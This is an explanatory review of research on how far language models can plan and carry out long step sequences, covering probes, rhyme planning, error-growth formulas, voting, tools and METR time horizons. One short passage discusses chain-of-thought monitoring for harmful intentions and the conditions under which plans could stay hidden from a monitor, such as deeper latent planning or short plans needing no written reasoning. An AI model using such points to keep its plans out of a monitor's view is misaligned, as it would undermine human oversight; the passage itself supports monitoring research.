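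The length of the reasoning was mostly unpredictable at the start. The exceptions were the odd-or-even task and Subsum, which asks for the largest sum you can make from a list without using neighbouring numbers. In both, a longer input leads to longer reasoning. In Cycle, where the length depends on how far the path runs, the early predictions were poor.

For questions about general knowledge, by contrast, the first few hidden states often carried some information about the final answer. But the probe's guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply at once, so Xu, Yu and colleagues regard the early signal as a rough impression rather than a plan.

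These findings are good evidence that models don't have a detailed plan before they start writing. They can't be converted into a number of moves, since eight tokens are only a few words and may not cover even one move. A probe can also miss information stored in a form it can't read. And because models choose their tokens partly at random, even a model with a firm plan wouldn't have fixed the exact wording.

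### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Poetry provides a clearer case of a model preparing something specific. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets (described in Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity that represented "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. When they altered this activity, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

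Hanna and Ameisen count a model's internal representation of a later word as latent planning only if it both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the preceding text to suit it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent "accountant" internally. Among the Qwen-3 models they examined in detail, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably.

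On couplets, the same models did only part of what Claude 3.5 Haiku had done. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme represented at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a substantial effect, since the model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without any interference. But the earlier words in the second line, unlike Haiku's, didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had.

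Other models differ in whether they use this kind of preparation. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, although a probe could read the rhyme from their hidden states at the same point. These two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar contrast between two smaller models: Gemma2 9B could be steered this way at the line break, but Llama 3.1 8B could not. Models therefore don't always use the information that a probe can find in them, which is also a reason for caution about the early hints of answers to knowledge questions.

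In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In general text, their probes did no better at that distance than guessing from word frequency. A model can thus prepare a word unusually early when the form of the text requires it. But preparing a rhyme eight tokens ahead is not comparable to tracing eight links in a star graph, because a rhyme is a single word that many different lines can end on, while each step in the graph depends on the one before.

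### Can people rely on reading the written reasoning?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis offer their depth ceiling as support for monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of harmful intentions, provided that similar limits hold for other kinds of reasoning. This monitoring works only if the model has to write its plans down. If latent planning is shallow, the model has to write out complicated plans, and a monitor can catch them.

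That condition matters because star graphs are an artificial task and the newest model tested dates from March 2026. The same experiments show that models can execute deeper strategies than they discover, so training that teaches a latent strategy step by step could unintentionally raise the limit on planning depth. Monitoring also has to account for simple plans, since GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the three-step graphs without writing any reasoning.

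## Is the limit set by the architecture or by training?

Training probably matters more than the architecture, at least for models that write out their reasoning. The most detailed case for an architectural limit puts it at 19 to 31 steps, but other reasoning models have kept track of a changing state for far more steps. Still, nobody seems to have properly tested whether training sets the limit in a large reasoning model.

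Architecture means the fixed design of a network, such as its number of layers and attention heads. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. If training causes the limit, developers can raise it with better data or more practice. An architectural limit would remain until someone changed the design or gave the model outside help.

### A risk of error that grows with every step

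In *The Deterministic Horizon* (ICML 2026), Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu argue that attention sets the limit. They think that as the model's written working gets longer, its attention is spread more thinly over the growing text, which makes it harder for the model to pick out the current state.

The simple formula for compounding errors gives every step the same risk. Guo and colleagues instead let the risk rise with the step number d:

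ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d / L

Here ε₀ is the base error, γ is the rate at which the risk grows, and L is the effective length, roughly the number of steps over which the model can still use its own earlier working. For GPT-4o, the estimated base error is 0.02, the growth rate is 0.15 and the effective length is 150. Dividing 0.15 by 150 gives 0.001, so the risk starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, reaching 3% at step 10 and 7% at step 50.

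If one mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of completing m steps is approximately:

P(m) = exp(−ε₀ × m − γ × m × (m + 1) / 2L)

At 22 steps, the base error contributes 0.02 × 22 = 0.44 to the exponent, and the growth contributes 0.15 × 22 × 23 / 300 = 0.253. The total is 0.693, and exp(−0.693) is 0.5, so GPT-4o should complete 22 steps about half the time. The table compares this with a constant 2% risk:

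| Steps | Success if the risk grows | Success if the risk stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 82% |
| 22 | 50% | 64% |
| 30 | 34% | 55% |
| 50 | 10% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 14% |

The growth in the error rate makes a big difference to accuracy at 100 steps but a smaller one to when accuracy falls to 50%. In a later revision of the paper, Guo and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would still reach 50% at about 35 steps without this growth. Much of the short horizon therefore comes from the ordinary 2% error rate, which they accept training can reduce.

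Even with a base error of zero, the halfway point would be only about 37 steps if the risk of error kept growing at the same rate. On this account, a model can get far beyond that only if its risk of error grows more slowly.

### The permutation puzzles

Guo and colleagues tested the formula mainly on puzzles in which a model has to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. To turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, for example, it can swap the 3 with the 1 and then with the 2. The puzzles needed between 5 and 60 swaps. The researchers prompted the model to write down each swap and the resulting row.

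They tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 and defined the "deterministic horizon" as the number of steps at which success falls to 50%:

| Model | Horizon on the permutation puzzles |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19 steps |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 steps |
| GPT-4o | 22 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 steps |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B | 28 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 steps |
| o3-mini | 31 steps |

The horizons were similar, at 19 to 30 steps, on tasks adapted from real software bugs, website navigation and database queries.

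These numbers measure execution more than planning. A solver can always find a shortest solution by repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, because each swap brings the row one step closer to the goal. This method needs no search and has no dead ends. A model that fails at 30 swaps has either lost track of the row or not followed the rule.

The first version of the paper also gives contradictory descriptions of the puzzles. The moves are swaps between neighbours, but the procedure for generating puzzles swaps items anywhere in the row. If those swaps counted as moves, a row of 16 items would never need more than 15, so a 60-step puzzle could not exist.

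### Does attention really spread out?

The attention measurements are the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism. Guo and colleagues recorded attention in five open models, because they couldn't look inside closed ones, using 500 permutation puzzles. They measured the entropy of the attention, which is higher when attention is more spread out. Entropy is 2 bits when attention is divided equally among four tokens and 3 bits when it is divided equally among eight.

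Attention entropy rose by at least 0.023 bits per step. Over 30 steps that adds about 0.7 bits, which is equivalent to spreading attention over 1.6 times as many tokens. Models were also less accurate when entropy was higher, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). In Llama-3.3-70B, this correlation was stronger in the later layers.

This correlation doesn't show that diffuse attention causes the mistakes. In the revision, Guo and colleagues point out that attention entropy rises and accuracy falls as a solution gets longer, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Some of the rise in entropy occurs simply because a longer text has more tokens to attend to. They now describe the measurements as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of it.

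The length of text a model can take in doesn't seem to be the problem. Cutting Llama-3.3-70B's limit from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 reduced its horizon only from 28 steps to 27. The horizon fell to 14 at 2,000 tokens, where the model could no longer fit its own working.

Even if diffuse attention causes the errors, training could still be responsible. Training determines where a network attends, so a model might learn to focus on the latest row and ignore the older ones. To show that the architecture prevents this, researchers would have to find that attention stays just as diffuse after extensive training on the task.

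### Unwilling or unable?

Guo and colleagues present their theory as an alternative to "simplicity bias", which they attribute to *When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper describes an inverted U, in which accuracy rises and then falls as the written reasoning gets longer. In the first version of their paper, Guo and colleagues summarise simplicity bias as a preference for shorter reasoning. A model with this preference could solve longer problems but tends to stop too soon.

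Guo and colleagues quote a formula from Wu and colleagues that gives the error at each step as T/(N × M), where T is the difficulty of the task, N the number of steps and M the ability of the model. The formula has no term for a preference. Splitting a task into more steps makes each one easier, but each step is also another chance to make a mistake, so there may be a best number of steps, beyond which further splitting does more harm than good. In their revision, Guo and colleagues describe this as an account of "sub-task difficulty", which fits the formula better and means that the two papers disagree less than the first version suggested.

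Guo and colleagues derived opposing predictions from the two theories:

| Test | Expected under simplicity bias | Expected under an architectural limit | Reported in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on solutions of the best length | gain of over 30% | gain of under 5% | 3.2% |
| Encouraging longer reasoning in the prompt | gain of over 10% | gain of under 2% | 0.9% |
| Agreement between models on which problems are hard | low | high | correlation of 0.85 |

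The small gain from encouragement is good evidence that the models weren't simply stopping early out of habit. Guo and colleagues found further evidence by comparing the states that models wrote down with the states their moves actually produced. If a model had only skipped steps, the states it did write should have been correct. But the share of correct states fell from 93% at a depth of 5 steps to 11% at 50 steps.

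These findings separate a model that could reason for longer but doesn't from one that can't, but they don't show whether the inability comes from the architecture or from training. A model that has never learned to track a long series of swaps will also write down wrong states, even if the prompt tells it to take its time.

Agreement between models also doesn't settle whether architecture or training sets the limit. Models may agree partly because some puzzles are harder for any solver. The correlation was still 0.73 after allowing for the number of steps, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Guo and colleagues attribute the highest correlation, 0.91 between Llama and Qwen, to similar pretraining. If similar pretraining can produce agreement between those two, it may also explain agreement between other models.

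### The fine-tuning test

The fine-tuning test is the only one of the three designed to change what a model has learned. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,000 worked solutions, each using the fewest possible steps and showing every intermediate state. Accuracy improved by 3.2% in the first version. Even when all the training examples took 30 to 40 steps, the model solved at most 15% of puzzles that needed more than 40.

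The first version describes the training procedure only for Llama, but it also lists results after fine-tuning for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The text reports that Llama gained 6.2 points on the shortest puzzles and 0.2 points on much longer ones. A table gives exactly the same gains for GPT-4o, so it is unclear which model some of the figures describe.

In the revision, Guo and colleagues report that the result comes from only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and that the gain was less than three percentage points. They add that larger models and more data are needed to tell whether the limit comes from the model's capacity or from too little training. This is a major concession, because the test was supposed to decide that question.

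The training used only 5,000 examples, whereas Saparov and colleagues used 883 million graphs to teach a small transformer to look 20 steps ahead without writing out intermediate steps. Tracking swaps in writing should be much easier to learn, but training one 8-billion-parameter model on so few examples can't show what all models of this kind could learn.

Another of their experiments may support the opposite conclusion. T5-Large, an older and much smaller model, solved 62% of puzzles with 26 to 40 steps, while GPT-4o solved 18%. Guo and colleagues credit T5's design, which lets part of the network read the input in both directions. But they trained T5 on this task and only prompted GPT-4o, so that training could equally explain the result. They acknowledge that the two scores aren't directly comparable.

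### Is there enough capacity?

The theoretical argument has a similar problem. In the first version, Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much information attention can carry, based on the number of attention heads, the size of each head and the length of the text. For GPT-4o the bound is about 11,275 bits, but that figure relies on unofficial estimates of the model's design, which OpenAI hasn't published.

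A row of 16 items has about 21 trillion possible orders, so identifying one takes about 44 bits. Recording the row at each of 50 steps would take about 2,212 bits, a fifth of the calculated capacity. A solver needs only the latest row, not the whole history, to work out the next swap.

In the revision, Guo and colleagues write that total capacity "is not the binding constraint". They now attribute the failures to a decline in how much information attention can deliver at each step. But the proof that fine-tuning can't help assumes that beyond the horizon, a puzzle requires more states than attention can track. The new explanation is possible, but its support comes from the attention measurements and the fitted curve, not from the capacity bound.

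The evidence for the growth formula is also weaker than it looks. To show that it fits best, the first version compares it with a "linear" formula, ε₀ + γ × d. But L is fixed at 150, so the two formulas differ only in the scale of γ. They should fit the data equally well, yet the table gives them different scores. The comparison with a constant error rate is more meaningful, and the growth formula fits much better in that comparison. In a separate experiment, Zhao also found that errors became more frequent as a run went on.

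Larger models had longer horizons. Guo and colleagues found that the horizon of four open models was close to 0.314 times the square root of the network's width, meaning the number of values it uses to represent each token. The formula gives 20 steps for Llama-3.1-8B (width 4,096) and 28 for Llama-3.3-70B (width 8,192). But the wider models also have about nine times as many parameters. According to the revision, a formula based on parameters alone fits equally well, so these four models can't show whether width or overall size is responsible.

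### A lost row or a bad move?

Guo and colleagues sorted 2,847 failed answers by type of mistake. The largest group, 35%, had "state transposition" errors, in which a model supposedly puts an item in the wrong position. They interpret these errors as a sign that attention failed to track the state. Another 27% misapplied moves, 21% stopped too early, 11% looped and 6% contained impossible states.

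In the first version's example of state transposition, the model tracks the state accurately but chooses a bad move. The goal is to put the row 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 in ascending order. The model swaps the second and third items and correctly writes the result as 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. Guo and colleagues mark this as an error because they think a different swap would have been better.

The recommended swap exchanges the 3 and the 2, which aren't neighbours in that row, so the rules of the puzzle forbid it. If the annotators labelled other answers in the same way, the largest category mixes planning mistakes with tracking mistakes. The attention theory explains why a model might misremember a row, but it doesn't explain as well why a model that knows the row would move an item the wrong way.

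### How does the range fit with much longer plans?

A ceiling of 19 to 31 steps is hard to reconcile with the long answers described earlier. GPT-5 kept a running total over 2,176 words at 80% accuracy. The theory covers this task, since Guo and colleagues apply it to any task in which a single wrong state makes the answer wrong, and their tests include chains of arithmetic.

To reach 80% success over 2,176 steps, a model's risk of error would have to grow more than 10,000 times more slowly than GPT-4o's, even if its base error were zero. The square-root formula can't account for such a difference, because it would require a network with a width of about 48 million, nearly 6,000 times that of Llama-3.3-70B.

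A running total may be easier to track than a row of 16 items because it is a single number. This concern mostly doesn't apply to Cheng and Ling's sliding puzzles, whose 16-square board requires a solver to track about as much information as the row. Astra's solutions to the longest of these puzzles averaged about 126 moves, and all were correct. At GPT-4o's error rates, the chance of getting 126 steps right would be about 1 in 37,000.

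Plans made of independent parts, such as GPT-5's 1,729-step lift plan, are weaker counterexamples, because a mistake in one part need not affect the next. The test conditions may also explain part of the gap. Guo and colleagues limited visible answers to 8,192 tokens, and their revision acknowledges that this may have lowered accuracy on the longest puzzles. But a plan of 20 or 30 swaps fits easily within that limit.

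The range of 19 to 31 steps most likely describes particular models on particular tasks. In the revision, Guo and colleagues call their figures "regime indicators rather than exact per-model constants". An architectural limit may still exist at a much higher number of steps, but the theory can't predict where, because its effective length comes from the same accuracy curves that it is meant to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their newest models, so part of the improvement could have come from changes in architecture.

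### When each step magnifies earlier errors

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, propose another built-in limit. They suggest that every prompt has a maximum length of useful reasoning, beyond which more planning makes the answer worse. They treat reasoning as a path that random noise pushes off course at each step. If each step also magnifies the existing deviation, small errors grow until the reasoning no longer makes sense.

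Their formula for the maximum number of steps is:

N* = ln(1 + Ψ × (ρ² − 1) / σ²) / (2 × ln ρ)

Here ρ is the factor by which each step multiplies an existing error, σ² is the amount of new noise per step, and Ψ is the total error that the reasoning can tolerate. Li and colleagues write the formula with the logarithm of ρ, but the result is the same. If the tolerance is 100, some made-up values show how it behaves:

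| Factor ρ | New noise per step | Maximum number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1 | 25 |
| 1.05 | 0.1 | 48 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 55 |
| 1 (errors neither grow nor shrink) | 1 | 100 |
| 0.95 (errors shrink) | 1 | no limit |

If the error rate is constant, making a tenth as many mistakes allows ten times as many steps, but if errors grow by 5% per step, cutting the noise to a tenth less than doubles the maximum length. How much a developer gains by making each step more reliable therefore depends on which theory is correct.

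The limit depends on ρ being greater than 1, which Li and colleagues assume is typical of complex tasks. That assumption is doubtful for written puzzle solutions. A model writes whole tokens, so a small disturbance inside the network disappears if the model still writes the right number. A reasoning model can also notice and fix a mistake, which reduces the error instead of magnifying it.

Researchers tested seven models on difficult mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. Accuracy rose and then fell both when they let models search a tree of ideas more deeply and when they took a majority vote among more separate answers. They regard both declines as signs of the same limit.

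The decline in accuracy with voting has a simpler explanation. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among hundreds of attempts will almost always choose the wrong answer, so accuracy can fall as votes are added, even if each chain of reasoning stays the same length.

The architecture alone doesn't fix ρ or σ², because training could make a model less noisy or better at recovering from errors. Halo, the remedy Li and colleagues propose, also suggests that the limit can move. It estimates uncertainty from how diffuse the model's attention is. When the total gets too high, Halo has the model summarise its progress, then deletes the old working so that the model continues from the summary. Li and colleagues report 76.4% success on RULER, a test with very long inputs, which is three times the score of an alternative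 method called AdaCoT.

If deleting old text restores accuracy, the text was part of the problem. Zhao's model also recovered when it started the second half of a task afresh. Both results support the idea that long written reasoning reduces a model's accuracy, but they don't show whether the architecture makes this unavoidable.

### The case for training

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* that models fail because the problems are more complex than those they were trained on. Reasoning models score extremely well on standard tests such as NLGraph, a set of graph problems written in ordinary language, but the researchers found that these tests contain only fairly simple problems.

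The Deep Reasoning Dataset comes with a procedure that can generate any number of problems at any chosen level of complexity. Some are questions about connections in a graph, and the rest require planning a proof in ordinary language. Reasoning models did well up to a certain complexity, beyond which their performance dropped abruptly.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured the complexity of large real-world datasets, including knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), interaction networks and sets of proofs. Most of the examples were simple enough for the models to handle, but each kind of dataset had a long tail of harder ones. A model can therefore seem to reason reliably in everyday use and still fail on unusually complex cases.

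One paper that found an abrupt drop in accuracy concludes that the field needs methods that work beyond "the complexity of examples in the training distribution". Limited training data is a natural explanation for the drop, but the drop doesn't prove it. A steady error rate per step can also produce an apparent collapse, as it does in the Tower of Hanoi. Companies rarely disclose what their models were trained on, so outsiders can't check whether accuracy drops at the point where the training examples run out.

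Small models provide firmer evidence because researchers can control everything the models learn. In the graph experiments of Saparov and colleagues, the depth that a transformer could search clearly followed the depths in its training data. But those models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the result may not apply to a large model with a long chain of thought.

### Which predictions separate the two explanations?

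A falling accuracy curve fits either explanation. To separate them, researchers have to change the training and keep the architecture the same, or the reverse. They can also change something that should matter only to a model that depends on familiar examples. The evidence so far is uneven:

| Test | If architecture sets the limit | If training sets the limit | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same network different training | the limit barely moves | the limit moves a lot | it moved a lot in small graph models, but little in one test on Llama-3.1-8B |
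| Rename everything in a puzzle | similar accuracy | lower accuracy | GPT-5 solved 152 tasks instead of 205 |
| Compare puzzles that need similar tracking | similar limits | longer limits on familiar puzzles | limits differ widely, but so does the difficulty of each choice |
| Change the width but not the size or training data | the limit follows the width | little change | apparently untested |
| Give a large model extensive practice on ever longer puzzles | gains stop near a fixed length | gains continue | apparently untested |

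The renaming test is the cleanest one on large models because it doesn't change the required plan length. Random strings do break into more tokens, and the longer text may strain attention. That could explain some of GPT-5's drop in solved tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same handicap and solved nearly as many tasks as with the original names.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 offer a rough version of the first test because they share a basic design. R1 could add up far longer lists of numbers, but it wrote its steps down, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of extra computation. It still shows that the design alone doesn't determine how many steps a model can carry out.

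The width test would require new models because the four open models in *The Deterministic Horizon* all have attention heads of the same size, and those with more heads are also larger overall. In the revision, Guo and colleagues say that separating the explanations would require models whose heads vary independently of model size. Training these at full scale would be expensive, but small ones might be enough to show whether the square-root rule holds.

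Extensive practice would be easier to provide, since a program can generate permutation puzzles and check the answers automatically. Researchers could train an open reasoning model on gradually longer puzzles and see whether its halfway point keeps rising. If it stopped at about 37 swaps however accurate the early steps became, that result would strongly support Guo and colleagues' formula. If it reached several hundred, a horizon of 19 to 31 steps would seem to result from too little practice.

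## Do tools, feedback and smaller steps remove the limit?

Tools, feedback and smaller steps can remove the limit on carrying out a known procedure, but they help much less when the model has to work out the moves itself. A small model from 2025 made more than a million correct Tower of Hanoi moves in a row when it had a rule to follow and a vote on every move. Two larger models that had to choose their own moves got stuck at eight disks or fewer, even though a program kept track of the disks for them.

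Each kind of help addresses a different difficulty. A program can carry out a long calculation, and if it also searches, it can find the plan. If the environment reports the state after every move, the model doesn't have to track it, but it still has to choose the moves. Dividing a task into short steps and checking each one keeps errors from accumulating, provided that someone knows what the steps are. Help achieves little when it addresses the wrong difficulty. A classical planner barely improved GPT-5-mini's results on the corridors because the model miscounted the squares, and no model solved the 8-puzzle even when given a list of legal moves.

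### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had failed with about eight disks. Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning. Each prompt contained the current position of the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The model replied with one move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next request.

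GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. That is very accurate, but over a million moves it would make about 1,000 mistakes. The researchers therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer had k more votes than any other. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability:

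p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle:

| Accuracy of a single answer | Required lead k | Wrong decisions | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically none |
| 99.9% | 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 99% | 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
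| 90% | 8 | 1 in 43 million | 98% |

At 99.9% accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead cuts the chance of a wrong decision by a factor of about 1,000. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a lead of three would give at least a 95% chance of success, and the system then solved the puzzle without error.

Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time, and one move needed 18 rounds of votes. In sample answers for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved the wrong disk. To reduce such shared mistakes, the system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong, with an error rate of about 10% above roughly 700 tokens.

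### What the votes cost

With at least three votes per move, the puzzle took more than 3.1 million requests. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the total cost for several models from their prices, error rates and typical answer lengths. GPT-4.1 mini was the cheapest proprietary option by thousands of dollars. More advanced reasoning models weren't accurate enough on single moves to justify their higher prices. The open model gpt-oss-20b would have cost less, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

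According to their formula, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves if each request covers one move. Longer requests eventually become very expensive because the votes have to agree on every move in the request. For a model that gets 99% of moves right, the formula implies that requests of 100 moves would cost about twice as much in total as single-move requests, and requests of 1,000 moves about 17,000 times as much. A request can therefore cover several moves, as long as the model has a reasonable chance of getting them all right.

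### The strategy was in the prompt

Every request included this procedure:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

With two disks, the procedure moves the small disk to the middle peg, the large disk to the third peg, and the small disk onto the large one. It produces the shortest solution for any even number of disks. Each move depends only on which disk moved last and which disks are on top, so the model never has to look ahead.

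The million-move result is about execution, as Meyerson and colleagues say, because they supplied the strategy and decided in advance how to divide the task.

In a preliminary experiment, the model also divided the task itself. Some copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The result is promising, but nobody has a way to split up a crowded Sokoban level that is as simple as the standard method schoolchildren learn for multiplication. If a model usually prefers a push that traps a box, adding votes also makes the system more likely to choose that push.

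*LEAD* tests the method of working on isolated steps as a baseline on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and points out that discarding the history stops earlier errors from building up in the text. The disadvantage is that a model shown only the current position has no evidence that something went wrong ten moves ago.

### Writing a program and running it

In Meyerson and colleagues' system, the model still carried out every step. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) let models hand the steps to a program. Their test uses a hidden formula with many terms. Each term has its own switch and three of 12 data bits, and it counts only if the switch and all three bits are 1. The formula gives 1 if an odd number of terms count, and 0 otherwise.

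The model receives the first g terms and 32 examples of inputs with their results. The next term's switch is on in every example, and the model has to work out which three data bits belong to that term. It can do so as follows:

1. For each example, work out the result that the known terms would give on their own.
2. Keep the examples in which the actual result is different. The new term must have counted in these, so its three data bits must all be 1.
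3. Find the data bits that are 1 in all the examples kept.

There are 220 possible answers, so a guess is right about 0.5% of the time. The researchers call g the depth. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from 2026, at high reasoning effort:

| Depth | Sol without code | Opus without code | Sol with code | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
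| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Four more requests to Sol at depth 255 ended in server errors. Even if these count as failures, running code raised its accuracy from 1% to 88%.

Koplow and colleagues present the collapse as a failure to reason about problems unlike those in the training data, but occasional mistakes could produce much the same results. About half the switches are on in each example, so depth 127 requires checking around 2,000 terms. If a model got one check in 580 wrong and any mistake made the answer wrong, it would succeed about 3% of the time at depth 127 and 66% at depth 15, which is close to what Opus achieved. Greater depth also means more calculation within a single step, not more moves planned ahead, because the model always receives the correct earlier terms and has to find only one more.

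In a control experiment, two small Qwen3 models could write a correct program but couldn't work through it without running it. The models first solved a step at depth 31 with code. The researchers then gave them the next step and told them they could no longer run anything, although the successful program and its output were still in the conversation. Accuracy was at most 0.4%, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help.

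The experiment is good evidence that code removes limits on execution, at least where a short, exact procedure exists. In a blog post about the work, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse*, Galanti (2026) cautions that the experiment doesn't establish how often the same collapse occurs in messier tasks.

### When the program finds the plan

A program that searches can also take over the planning. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that Shojaee and colleagues had measured the effect of forbidding tools rather than a limit on reasoning. They gave River Crossing puzzles to OpenAI's o4-mini. Without tools, the model failed with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved them, and so did GPT-4o.

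The two models usually solved these puzzles by writing a breadth-first search, which tries all plans of one move, then all plans of two moves, and so on. Ten people and a boat can be arranged in at most 2,048 ways, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. The program found the plan, although the models had to describe the rules correctly and recognise that a search would work.

With 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, there are about two trillion arrangements, too many for this approach. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but wrong method and did not detect that the answer was invalid. o4-mini also started with a wrong method, but simulated the crossings, detected that the plan failed, and switched to a correct method that keeps each pair together.

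Khan and colleagues base this comparison on a few recorded conversations and give no success rates. Twenty pairs with a four-seat boat is also one of the easier versions of the puzzle, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it for 100 pairs without tools. Their most useful observation is how o4-mini recovered. The simulation showed that the plan was wrong while there was still time to change it, without showing what to do instead.

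### Seeing the board but choosing badly

Feedback from an environment doesn't always lead to better choices. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a Tower of Hanoi program. The models moved one disk at a time and could see all their previous moves. The program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position.

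With this setup, both models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution in one answer. It should have helped a lot if they had failed only because they lost track of the disks. They got stuck in loops. With eight disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a sequence they had already tried from the same position. As the number of disks grew, their choices became less like those of a perfect player, but also less like random moves. Su and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fixed habits that happen to work on small puzzles.

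The researchers suggest that a model writing the whole solution can recite one it has memorised, whereas moving step by step forces it to deal with each position separately. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also ran each condition only once. They used the reasoning versions of the models only in the test that asked for the whole solution in one answer, so their results don't show how a reasoning model would do with the same feedback.

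Meyerson and colleagues also asked for one move at a time in the same puzzle and got the opposite result. Voting can't explain most of the difference, because GPT-4.1 mini's first answer was right about 999 times in 1,000. The main reason is probably that its prompt included the rule for choosing the next move, while Claude and DeepSeek had to choose moves without being given a rule. Those two were also shown their earlier moves, which may have made them more likely to repeat mistakes.

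### Measuring tasks by human time

AI agents can now finish software projects that take people days, which seems inconsistent with failures on puzzles of a few dozen moves. The usual evidence for the agents' success is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an agent is expected to complete at a given rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

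The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. Even the larger set was soon too easy to measure the best models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

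METR's latest results, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), are based on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

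The exact length of the time horizon is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were consistently too high or too low. A horizon reported as 40 hours could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

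### Why hours don't convert into moves

The time a person takes to solve a problem doesn't show how many actions the solution contains, because it includes reading, thinking and failed attempts. At one move per second, a person needs about 17 minutes to make the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The same person might spend an hour on a Sokoban level with a 60-move solution, or a day looking for a bug that takes one line to fix.

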